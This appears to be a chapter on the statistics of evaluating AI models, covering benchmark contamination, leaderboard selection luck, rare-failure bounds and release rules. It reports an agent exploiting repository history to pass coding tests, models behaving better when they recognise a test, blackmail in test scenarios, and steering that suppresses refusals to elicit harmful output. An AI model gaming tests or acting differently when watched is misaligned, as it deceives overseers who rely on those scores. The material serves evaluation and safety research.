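A language model's training data may also contain the test. GSM8k is a public set of grade-school math word problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems in the same style, all written by people without help from a language model. They called the new set GSM1k and kept it private. They matched the two sets on the estimated number of solution steps and the size of the answers.

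They then checked whether the new problems were harder. People shown four GSM8k problems and one new problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from the old set and 4.36 from the new one. Two language models that were too old to have trained on GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

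Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8 points lower. The Phi and Mistral model families did worse on the new set at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. The strong models serve as a reference because they were tested on both sets. But they might also have been less affected by slightly harder problems, so the checks with people and old models are still needed.

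Luck was probably a small part of the larger drops. GSM8k has about 1,300 test problems. If a developer used them to choose the best of 20 equally good variants, each with a true pass rate of 60%, and the variants' results had a correlation of 0.6, the winner's score would be about 1.6 points too high. The 8-point drop is the largest of many, so it probably includes some luck, but picking the largest drop wouldn't produce the same pattern across a whole family of models.

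More direct evidence of leaks is that models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k problems also tended to have larger drops, although the relationship was moderate (squared rank correlation 0.36). A model that has seen leaked problems can still be able to solve new ones. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting. Zhang, Da and colleagues doubt that the company protected only its largest model from leaked data, so they suspect that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the test.

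Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Choosing models by their rank on a leaderboard that includes GSM8k favours those that were lucky on its items, tuned to it or trained on it. Comparing them with unselected models can't separate these three causes, although a large drop makes luck alone unlikely.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

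Chatbot Arena is a platform where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. It turns the votes into ratings, and a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of the time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many private variants and published only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for image tasks. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also competes on the platform.

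*The Leaderboard Illusion* measured the effect of luck alone by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy got a rating of 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the platform, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company exploits this noise when it publishes the higher of two ratings. With intervals of about ±21 points, the higher rating of two identical copies would be about 6 points too high on average.

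Two different variants of a larger model got 1097 and 1059. This gap is harder to explain by luck, and a company that publishes the better variant may really be publishing a better model. In its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena criticises a simulation by Singh and colleagues for mixing up the effect of luck with that of real differences between variants. The simulation draws variants with different true ratings and plots the highest, so part of the gain comes from finding a better model. Singh and colleagues also report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

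LMArena estimates that luck adds only about 11 points to the best rating among 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports this: a rating based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best rating among 50 identical variants would be about 14 points too high, and among 27 about 13. Singh and colleagues suggest limiting companies to, for example, three variants at a time, which would reduce the excess to about 5 points. They also want the platform to publish every rating, including those of variants a company would prefer to withdraw.

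LMArena adds that the bias fades as new votes come in. If a company tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena plans to mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model has received 2,000 votes after its release. If the rating pools old and new votes, though, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce a 13-point bias only to about 8 points. A rating based on only the new votes would have no selection bias.

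New votes don't correct for tuning to the platform's users. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. If it does carry over, new users of the same kind would still prefer the tuned model, and only a different kind of test would show the drop.

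A fresh score can also be lower because it belongs to a different policy, so the developer should first check whether the old and new scores come from the same one. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement gave an LMArena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A week later the standard model was in 32nd place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to appeal to human voters (also quoted in Willison, 2025).

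### Public and private coding benchmarks

Coding benchmarks often take their tasks from public repositories, where models can learn the original fixes. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites an OpenAI test in which every leading model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It also cites research showing that models reproduce these fixes far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark. Luck in choosing a model would not produce either result. The paper's own benchmark has 100 newly written tasks, 76 of them private.

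*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the effect of publicity on each model by subtracting its score on unpublished tasks of similar difficulty from its score on the public tasks. In one comparison it describes, models did roughly three times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on control tasks, and were about six times as good at finding the files to change. The comparison was observational, so differences between the tasks could also have contributed.

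SWE-Bench Pro tests models on both public and private code. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports 731 public tasks, 276 tasks from 18 private startup codebases, and a held-out set of 858. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the private ones, and GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, a software company's page that collects scores from several leaderboards, gives later results, including four models that ran with the same agent software on both sets.

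| Model | Public tasks (%) | Private tasks (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5 | 51.5 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 43.4 | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0 | 44.7 | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9 | 47.1 | 4.8 |

The public leader, Muse Spark 1.1, dropped by 10.0 points, and the other three dropped by 10.3 on average. So the leader shows no sign of extra luck, but this comparison could easily miss a point or two of inflation, because its standard error is at least 2 points, mostly due to the small number of private tasks. Luck can't explain the shared drop of about 10 points. Even if all 25 models on the public leaderboard were equally good, with a correlation of 0.6, the leader's score would be only about 2.2 points too high.

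The shared drop could come from leaked public tasks, harder private code or both. To find out, researchers could have programmers who know neither codebase attempt both kinds of task, as Zhang, Da and colleagues did with the mathematics problems. The drops also range from 4.8 to 15.7 points across models, which might reflect different exposure to the public code or different strengths.

A change of setup can create a large drop by itself. GPT-5's public score on this benchmark is now 41.8%, from a later run. Subtracting its old private score of 14.9% gives a drop of 27 points, but the drop in the original setup was only about 8. Agent software can make a similar difference. In Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the smallest GPT-5.4 model solved 37.4% of the tasks with one agent program and 52.1% with another. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in these tests, above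 the 53.4% its developer had reported, so independent results aren't always lower.

Faults in the test environment can also help some agents. Morph describes a report that the test environments contained each repository's full history, including the original fix. Claude Opus 4.6, running on the agent program mini-swe-agent, exploited this on 21 of 100 tasks. The four models in the table used the same program, and Scale has not said whether their runs came before or after a repair. A developer can detect this exploit by reading records of the agent's actions, but not from the pass rates.

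The scoring rule may be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. Software engineers judged 249 of them (34%) broken, and investigator agents with a human reviewer judged 200 broken. Some tests require details that the instructions leave out or contradict, so they reject good solutions. In one task, the instructions showed one space at the start of a line, but the hidden test required two. Other tests check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. If these faults are more or less common in private tasks than in public ones, that alone would create a gap between the two scores.

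A solution can also pass the automatic tests without being good enough to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers reviewed AI agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks and would have rejected many that passed the tests. They also reviewed the original human solutions. Like the comparison with unselected policies, this provides a baseline, because strict reviewers will reject some of the human work too.

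These results are also going out of date quickly. The best score on the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In September 2026, Scale released a revised version with 642 checked tasks, and Scale Labs reports that the leading models score about 99% on it. At that level, the best models' scores can differ very little, whether through luck or ability.

A newly written benchmark may measure something different from the old one. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE, a set of original coding tasks whose solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the DeepSWE tasks, about 11 points more than the 58.6% developers had reported for it on the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%, about 11 points less than its reported 69.2%. Because the tasks and the agent software both differed, a developer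 can't use either change to estimate how much luck or leaks affected the old score.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Test scenarios often have invented company names, tidy documents and an obvious temptation, which are rare in ordinary use. If training rewarded good behaviour mainly in such scenarios, the model could learn to treat these features as a cue to behave well. Its score would then be accurate for tests but too high for deployment, however many test items the developer used.

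Recognising a test is easy to confuse with narrow learning because both can produce the same drop in score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in scenarios like those in its training, but it misbehaved more often than a later model in other scenarios. It might have recognised the familiar scenarios as tests, or it might not have learned how to behave in other situations.

To tell them apart, the developer can write each item in two versions that differ only in how much they look like a test. One might use a placeholder company and a neat list of files, and the other might copy the names, clutter and typing errors of real requests. Suppose that, out of 400 such pairs, a model passes only the test-like version in 30, only the realistic version in 10, and gets the same result on both in the rest. Its pass rate is then 5 points lower on the realistic versions. If the versions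 made no difference, a split at least this uneven in favour of the test-like version would happen about one time in 900.

The clutter might also make the task harder. The developer can check this with tasks where the model has no reason to behave differently in a test, such as finding a date in the same files. If the model does as well on these tasks with the clutter as without it, difficulty is a less likely explanation. Comments such as "this looks like a test" in the model's written reasoning are also useful evidence, although a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

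If the two versions give the same result, the model may still have recognised both as tests. Comparing the winner with unselected policies won't help if they all come from the same base model, because they probably share the habit. The developer needs to compare test results with behaviour in real use, graded in the same way.

### How much of the drop is luck?

Selection luck seems to be a minor cause of the large, well-studied drops. It could explain at most about 0.6 of the 11.7 points lost on ImageNet, and perhaps 2 of the 10 lost on SWE-Bench Pro. In Kaggle competitions scored on accuracy, where people had reused the same test items many times, scores on the private items were usually within 2 points of scores on the public items.

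But these studies examined why scores fell in general, and most of the models in them weren't winners. A developer choosing between the top two policies, or comparing a policy with a release threshold, often has to decide based on a difference of a point or two. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimated luck in the top score was slightly larger than the typical margin by which a new model took the lead, so luck can decide which model leads even if it explains only a tenth of the drop on a new test set.

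Xu and colleagues add that this kind of luck affects private benchmarks too. Keeping the items secret prevents leaks, but it doesn't reduce sampling noise, and private sets are often small because their items are expensive to write. After a developer has dealt with leaks and faulty graders, luck may make up most of the remaining inflation.

Luck matters little when the test has thousands of items, one policy is clearly ahead, or the candidates give nearly the same answers. It matters most when the test is small and many policies have similar scores but give different answers. With 50 selection items instead of 500, the inflation in the running example would be about 7.7 points, almost as large as the biggest drop on GSM1k.

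## Choosing on rare failures

Some safety tests count rare harmful outputs or actions, and the developer keeps the version of the model with the fewest. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in its training, and runs each on the same 300 prompts. Suppose also that every checkpoint has a true failure rate of 1%, so each fails on three of the 300 prompts on average.

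The chance that one such checkpoint passes all 300 prompts is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the checkpoints' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 63%. So the developer will probably ship a checkpoint that has a perfect record but is as harmful as the other 19.

### What a clean record rules out

A policy that fails on each prompt with probability u passes all N prompts with probability (1 − u)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for u gives the rule of three, an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/N at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without complications. For 300 prompts the bound is 1%, but it holds only if the developer chose the checkpoint before the evaluation.

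If the developer picks a clean checkpoint from a list of K, a union bound divides the 5% by K, which gives

upper bound ≈ ln(K/0.05) / N.

For 20 checkpoints this is about 6/N, or 2% with 300 prompts.

| Number of checkpoints | Chance of a clean record, independent errors | Chance of a clean record, correlation 0.6 | Upper bound after zero failures | Prompts needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
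| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1.0% | 300 |
| 5 | 22% | 14% | 1.5% | 460 |
| 20 | 63% | 16% | 2.0% | 600 |
| 100 | 99% | 16% | 2.5% | 760 |

The third column assumes that 60% of each checkpoint's failures come from prompts on which every checkpoint fails. A checkpoint can then have a clean record only if the test set contains none of those prompts, which has a 16% chance of happening. In that case, at least one of 20 checkpoints will almost certainly have a clean record, so testing more than 20 makes almost no difference.

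With this much overlap, the 2% bound is too cautious, and about 1.6% would be enough. If all the checkpoints failed on exactly the same prompts, the bound would return to 1%. A developer can check whether the failures fall on the same prompts, but 20 checkpoints with about three failures each give only a rough estimate of the overlap.

Selection also weakens the evidence that a clean record gives an outsider. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from a security company's research lab, measures evidence by how much more likely a result is under one failure rate than under another. A clean record on 300 prompts is 4.5 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%. But if a company tested 20 independent checkpoints with the same failure rate and reported only that one was clean, the ratio is just 1.6, because such a report is likely at either rate.

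The developer knows more than the outsider, because they can use the records of the other 19 checkpoints to judge what rate is plausible for the clean one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue for using such knowledge. In their example, an old contrast agent for medical imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, they estimate the new agent's risk at 0.022%, with an upper limit of 0.11%.

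Suppose the checkpoints' true failure rates have a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The estimated failure rate for a checkpoint with no observed failures is then about 0.6%, with an upper limit of about 1.1%. If this prior is right, these figures need no further correction for selection, but they depend heavily on the prior. Winkler and colleagues found that when the count is zero, even priors meant to carry no information give very different answers.

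### Three options and one rare loss

A rare failure can mislead the developer even when there are only a few candidates. Kleywegt and Shapiro show this with three options and an outcome that has probability 1/(k + 1), where k can be any positive number. The table adapts their example to an invented choice between three ways for an AI agent to handle invoices, with k set to 999, so one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent. The score is the money saved per invoice compared with the current procedure.

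| Policy | Ordinary invoice | Fraudulent invoice | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | +1 | −1,998 | −1 |
| Follow the present procedure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Investigate every invoice | −2 | +999 | −1 |

The present procedure is the best policy, but it can't score highest on any test set of 500 or fewer invoices. With 300 test invoices, there is a 74% chance that none is fraudulent, in which case paying at once scores highest, with +1 on every invoice. If the test includes a fraudulent invoice, that single case dominates the average and investigating everything scores highest.

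In general, the sample needs more than k/2 items, and because k can be arbitrarily large, the required sample size has no upper limit. Even a sample of that size doesn't guarantee that the present procedure wins, because it wins only when the share of fraudulent invoices in the sample is between about half and twice the true share. That happens about 45% of the time with 2,000 invoices and 93% of the time with 10,000.

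Like the policy of paying at once, an agent that deletes files without asking for confirmation is slightly faster on nearly every task and does great damage on a few. If the test set contains none of those few tasks, the agent looks best.

The usual error estimates don't reveal this. On a sample without fraud, paying at once scores +1 every time, so the standard deviation of its scores is zero. A bootstrap doesn't help because it can only redraw invoices that are already in the sample. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024) find in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* that the ordinary bootstrap leaves risk estimates too low for this reason. They study an insurer whose risk measure weights large losses exponentially more than small ones. Sample estimates of this measure are too low on average even for a decision fixed in advance, and optimising adds the optimiser's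 curse.

Their remedy is to fit a smooth distribution to the observed losses, paying special attention to the tail, and draw the bootstrap samples from it. In their insurance problem, choosing settings by uncorrected validation risk could lead to significantly higher risk on new data. The correction still infers what larger losses look like from the observed ones, so there is no tail to fit if an agent's test results are all +1.

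### Larger samples and better-aimed ones

The simplest remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint on a large held-out sample, where the ordinary rule of three applies. In the example, if the checkpoint has no failures in 300 new runs, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. Getting the same bound by enlarging the selection set would take 300 more prompts for each of the 20 checkpoints, or 6,000 runs.

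Reducing the bound tenfold takes ten times as many clean runs: about 3,000 for 0.1%, 30,000 for 0.01% and 300,000 for 0.001%. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. At a million requests a day, even a 0.001% failure rate means ten failures a day.

Clustered prompts also weaken these bounds. Suppose the 300 prompts are variations on 12 templates, and results on the same template have a correlation of 0.1. Under the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends for such data, a checkpoint with a 1% failure rate has about a 23% chance of showing no failures, compared with 5% with independent results.

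A developer can reduce the number of runs by testing where failures are likely. Suppose 1% of real requests concern dangerous chemicals, and the harmful output can occur only there. If a policy handles 3,000 such requests without a failure, the developer can bound its failure rate on them at 0.1%, and therefore its overall rate at 0.001%. Getting the same bound from random requests would take 300,000 of them. The smaller test depends on knowing the 1% share and on being right that the failure can't occur elsewhere.

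### Sampling from a less safe version

Failures can also be rare because a model usually refuses a request but occasionally complies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five open-weight models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always gave its most likely response, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each question 10,000 times with some randomness. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6% and 64%. Llama looked like the safer of the two in small samples, but Qwen was safer beyond about 1,000 answers per question, so a developer who compared only a few answers could have picked the model that was less safe over many answers.

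A model judged the answers, and its mistakes matter at this scale. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the questions, even if no answer was harmful.

Importance sampling avoids generating thousands of refusals. The developer samples from an altered model that fails often, and gives each failure a weight that corrects for the alteration. If p(x) is the probability that the real model gives response x, q(x) is the probability that the altered model does, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, then the estimate from n responses is

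(1/n) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x).

Suppose the real model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times and the altered model does so half the time, and each harmful response is 5,000 times as likely from the altered model. About 250 of 500 responses from the altered model will be harmful. Each gets a weight of 1/5,000, so the weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of about 1 in 10,000 for the real model. If the 500 responses came from the real model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

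Angell and colleagues make the altered model by steering, which means adding a vector to the original model's internal activations to make refusals less likely. To keep the altered model close to the original, they can mix the two models' predictions or switch back to the original after the first few words. They tune these settings on a tenth of the questions. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

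The method requires a reliable judge and access to the model's weights. The altered model must also be able to produce every harmful response that the original can. Mixing in the original model guarantees this formally, but a kind of failure that steering doesn't encourage may still be too rare to appear. The estimate will then usually be too low.

This seems to happen in practice. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested the method of Angell and colleagues. On requests about disinformation, it estimated a harmful rate of 1.8%, compared with 2.6% from direct sampling. On requests involving hate and harassment, it estimated 2.1% when the rate was 3.8%. On illegal goods, however, its estimate was too high, at more than twice the true rate of 0.25%. The error grew when they widened the definition of harm after sampling.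 In a test of toxic stories, the estimate was within 4% of the reference under the original definition but 58% too low under the broadest one, because the altered model had concentrated on stories that met the original definition.

Liu and colleagues propose sampling only from the real model. They generate many responses in parallel, pause at intervals, and group the partial responses by how they seem to be developing. They copy responses in groups that have few and drop some from groups that have many, adjusting the weights to keep each group's total weight the same. The final weights of the harmful responses add up to an unbiased estimate, however the responses are grouped. When they widened the definition of harm, the versions that grouped responses by the model's internal activations stayed within 3% of the reference.

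An unbiased estimate can still be wrong most of the time. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, 91% of runs with random grouping returned zero, and a few very high estimates offset them in the average. The best grouping cut the share of zeros to 3%, but it was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

If a developer compares 20 checkpoints this way, the lowest estimate will tend to come from a run that missed the failures. A fresh estimate for the chosen checkpoint removes the bias from picking the lowest one, but it doesn't help if the method misses the same kind of failure every time.

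### Searching for rare inputs

The methods above start from a given prompt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) instead studies how often a random input makes a model produce a particular word or word fragment. Direct sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20, because both give zero failures in any sample of practical size. Importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the output, so it is at least as hard as searching for a failure, and its estimate is zero if it finds none.

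Their alternative extrapolates from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs to activations that would produce the rare output. In their tests on very small models, importance sampling did better. But before comparing the methods, they adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the known answers, which a developer wouldn't have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared the methods without that adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs, while Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method was closer to the truth on average, but its estimates varied more. It did better than Wu and Hilton's when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, and worse when underestimates counted much more. For a safety decision, a method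 that tends to overestimate may therefore be the better choice, even if it is less accurate.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A test with no failures can still show which prompts come closest to causing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use those prompts to forecast failures among far more prompts than they test. For each prompt they estimate the elicitation probability, p, the chance that one response shows the unwanted behaviour. They then fit a line to the ten highest values, relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extend it.

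Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10⁴. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of prompts increases tenfold. If each further tenfold increase also cuts the exponent by a third, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the prompts were too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which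 takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions.

With forecasts of failure rates, a developer can compare checkpoints that all showed no failures in evaluation. But if 28% of forecasts are wrong by more than a factor of ten, about five or six of every 20 will be that far off, and the lowest forecast is likely to be an underestimate.

The method also assumes that the tested prompts come from the same distribution as those in use. Even small changes in wording can matter. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful questions without trying to defeat the safeguards, the estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question to the model Phi-4, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The second figure was the highest estimate from 25 rewordings, so luck may have raised it, but in direct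 sampling the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner.

Angell and colleagues used 30% of these rewordings to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. The second group was only a little more than twice as large as the first, so this is weak evidence about how well such forecasts work for millions of prompts.

### What adversarial testers measure

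Red-teamers try to make a model fail, often changing their approach after each attempt. If they succeed, they have shown that the failure is possible, and no number of clean records can disprove that. Their success rate measures how often a certain kind of attacker succeeds with a certain amount of effort, not how often ordinary users will encounter the failure. As Jones and colleagues point out, an optimised attack can find failures too rare to come up in use and miss others because it searched in the wrong place.

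An unsuccessful attack is informative if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model and failed against an acceptable one. In an illustration by Kaur, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to get equally strong evidence that a failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, five failed campaigns would provide slightly less evidence than that single one.

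Developers can find out how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models by running it on a model known to have the flaw. They should count whole campaigns rather than individual attempts, because a tester's 100 attempts make up only one trial if each is informed by the last.

Choosing the checkpoint that survives red-teaming reintroduces the optimiser's curse. Suppose all 20 checkpoints have a flaw that a red-teaming campaign finds 90% of the time. If the developer runs one independent campaign on each, the chance that at least one checkpoint survives is 88%. A second independent campaign on the survivor would find the flaw 90% of the time.

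### Monitoring after release

Real use supplies far more requests than any test, they come from the distribution that matters, and none of them influenced the choice of checkpoint. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests has a 95% chance of appearing within 300,000. If monitoring detects only half of the failures, it takes 600,000 requests to have the same chance of detecting one, and by then users will have experienced about six failures on average. Releasing the model to a few users first gives the developer time to react, but monitoring is a poor substitute for testing when a single failure would be a disaster.

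Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among recent requests, which can rise before any failure occurs. The developer can then update the forecast as usage changes, without assuming the original test prompts were representative.

The developer also has to decide how seriously to take an alarm, and a cautious bound can mislead here. Winkler and colleagues describe a screening programme for a rare disorder that had tested about 13,000 newborns without a positive result when the daughter of Smith, one of the co-authors, tested positive. If the test's false-positive rate is set to the upper bound from the rule of three, her chance of having the disorder is 1.8%. With their best estimate of that rate, based partly on expert advice, her chance is 5.3%. Likewise, if a monitor has checked 13,000 harmless responses without a false alarm, a developer who uses the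 upper bound as its false-alarm rate will take the first alarm too lightly.

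## Writing the release rule

If all the policies ran on the same items, it is usually reasonable to choose the one with the highest observed score. To decide whether to release that policy at all, the developer compares a score with a fixed threshold, and that score has to come from held-out items.

A release rule is a written procedure for deciding from that score whether to release the policy. The developer should write it before the test, because anything left open, such as which version to test or what to do about crashed runs, is easy to settle in the policy's favour once the results are in.

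### A rule for the running example

With 2,000 held-out items and a 72% threshold, the rule might read as follows:

1. The developer names one policy and freezes its weights, prompt, tools and settings. Any later change makes it a new candidate.
2. The policy runs once on each of the 2,000 items, under a scoring rule fixed beforehand. Crashes and timeouts count as failures.
3. The policy passes if the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate is at least 72%. With independent items, this takes 1,474 passes, or 73.7%.
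4. The policy must also pass every other test on a list drawn up in advance.
5. The developer gets one attempt.
6. If the policy fails, the current version stays in use, and the developer learns only that the new one failed.
7. Somebody outside the development team keeps the items, runs the test and logs every attempt, including abandoned ones.

The third step compares a confidence limit with the threshold because the held-out score still contains sampling error. The table shows how often policies of different quality would pass this rule and how often they would pass if the developer required only a score of 72%.

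| True pass rate | Passes with a score of at least 72% | Passes with a lower limit of at least 72% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 71% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 72% | 51% | 5% |
| 73% | 85% | 25% |
| 74% | 98% | 63% |
| 74.5% | over 99% | 80% |
| 75% | over 99% | 91% |

With the simpler rule, a policy just below the threshold passes about half the time. With the confidence limit, it passes at most 5% of the time, but a policy needs a true pass rate of about 74.5%, 2.5 points above the threshold, to pass four times out of five. About 1.7 of those points guard against an inadequate policy passing by chance, and the other 0.8 allow for a good policy scoring below its true rate.

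To plan the test, the developer can turn this around and calculate the number of items for a given margin:

N ≈ p(1 − p) × [(1.645 + 0.842) / margin]².

The margin is how far above the threshold a policy's true pass rate has to be for an 80% chance of passing. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for 95% and 80%. The policy would need a true pass rate of 76.9% with 500 items, or 73.1% with 10,000. Reducing the margin to one percentage point takes about 12,400 items.

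These figures assume independent items. If the 2,000 items come from 100 repositories and the design effect is 2.9, as calculated earlier, the pass mark rises to about 74.8%, and a policy needs a true pass rate of about 76.2% to have an 80% chance of passing.

### What happens after a failure

Suppose a developer tests a policy whose true pass rate is just under 72%, and retests it on 2,000 new items each time it fails. The policy has about a 5% chance of passing on the first attempt, 23% within five attempts and 64% within 20. Using new items doesn't prevent this. Each score is unbiased by itself, but the developer stops at the first one that reaches 73.7% and reports it, and that score is at least 1.7 points too high. This is the optimiser's curse again, with the developer choosing among test results for one policy instead of among policies.

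A second test is legitimate if the developer plans it from the start and splits the 5% chance of wrongly passing a policy between the two tests. For example, the policy could pass if it scored at least 74.0% on the first 2,000 items. Otherwise, it would run on 2,000 more and pass if it scored at least 73.4% on all 4,000. A policy with a true pass rate of 74.5% would then pass about 95% of the time, instead of 80% with a single test, and use about 2,600 items on average. If the developer added the second batch only after seeing a failure, and applied the ordinary 5% test each time, a policy at the threshold would have about an 8% chance of passing.

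More often, the developer will want to fix the policy. The fixed version is a new candidate and needs its own attempt, which must either be one of several planned from the start or use new items.

### Several criteria and several finalists

A release usually depends on more than one test, such as usefulness, harmful outputs and performance in each main language. If the policy has to pass all of them, the developer can run each at the full 5% level, because a policy that is inadequate on any criterion still has at most a 5% chance of passing that criterion's test. However, requiring a policy to pass every test also makes good policies more likely to be rejected. If a good policy has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has only a 41% chance of passing all four. For an overall chance of 80%, it would need about a 95% chance of passing each test.

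If passing any one test is enough, the developer has to divide the 5% between the tests, because each test gives an inadequate policy another chance to pass. Combining the criteria into one weighted score avoids this problem, but then a policy can make up for harmful outputs with better performance on ordinary requests.

A developer who tests five policies on the held-out set and may release any that passes needs the same 74.3% pass mark as for five planned attempts. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) describes a more lenient approach that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of inadequate policies among those that pass. Under the usual procedure, all five finalists would pass if each scored at least 73.7%. This suits a developer who will deploy several policies and can tolerate an occasional bad one, but a developer for whom one bad release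 would be a disaster should divide the allowed error among the finalists instead.

### When a weaker rule is right

The strict rule rejects many good policies. In the earlier example, 20 policies had true pass rates spread around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the policy chosen on 500 items had a true pass rate of about 73.1% on average. That is above the threshold, but a policy with this rate would pass the strict rule only about 28% of the time.

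Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how bad each mistake is. If wrongly releasing a policy is C times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, and the developer has no other information about the policy, they should release it when the chance that it meets the threshold is at least C/(C + 1). A 95% confidence limit is therefore appropriate if a wrong release is 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection. If it is only three times as bad, the developer needs 75% confidence, and the pass mark falls to 72.7%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a score of 72% is enough.

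The choice of rule also depends on the likely quality of the candidates. If every candidate has a true pass rate of either 70% or 74%, requiring only a score of 72% lets through 3% of the bad ones and 98% of the good ones. The strict rule stops nearly all of the bad ones but also rejects 37% of the good ones. The two rules differ most for policies close to the threshold, and for many products a policy half a percentage point below it does little harm. A developer can therefore justify a weaker rule if the harm grows gradually with the shortfall and the release is easy to reverse. The strict rule suits failures that are severe or hard to undo, and rare failures need the zero-failure bounds.

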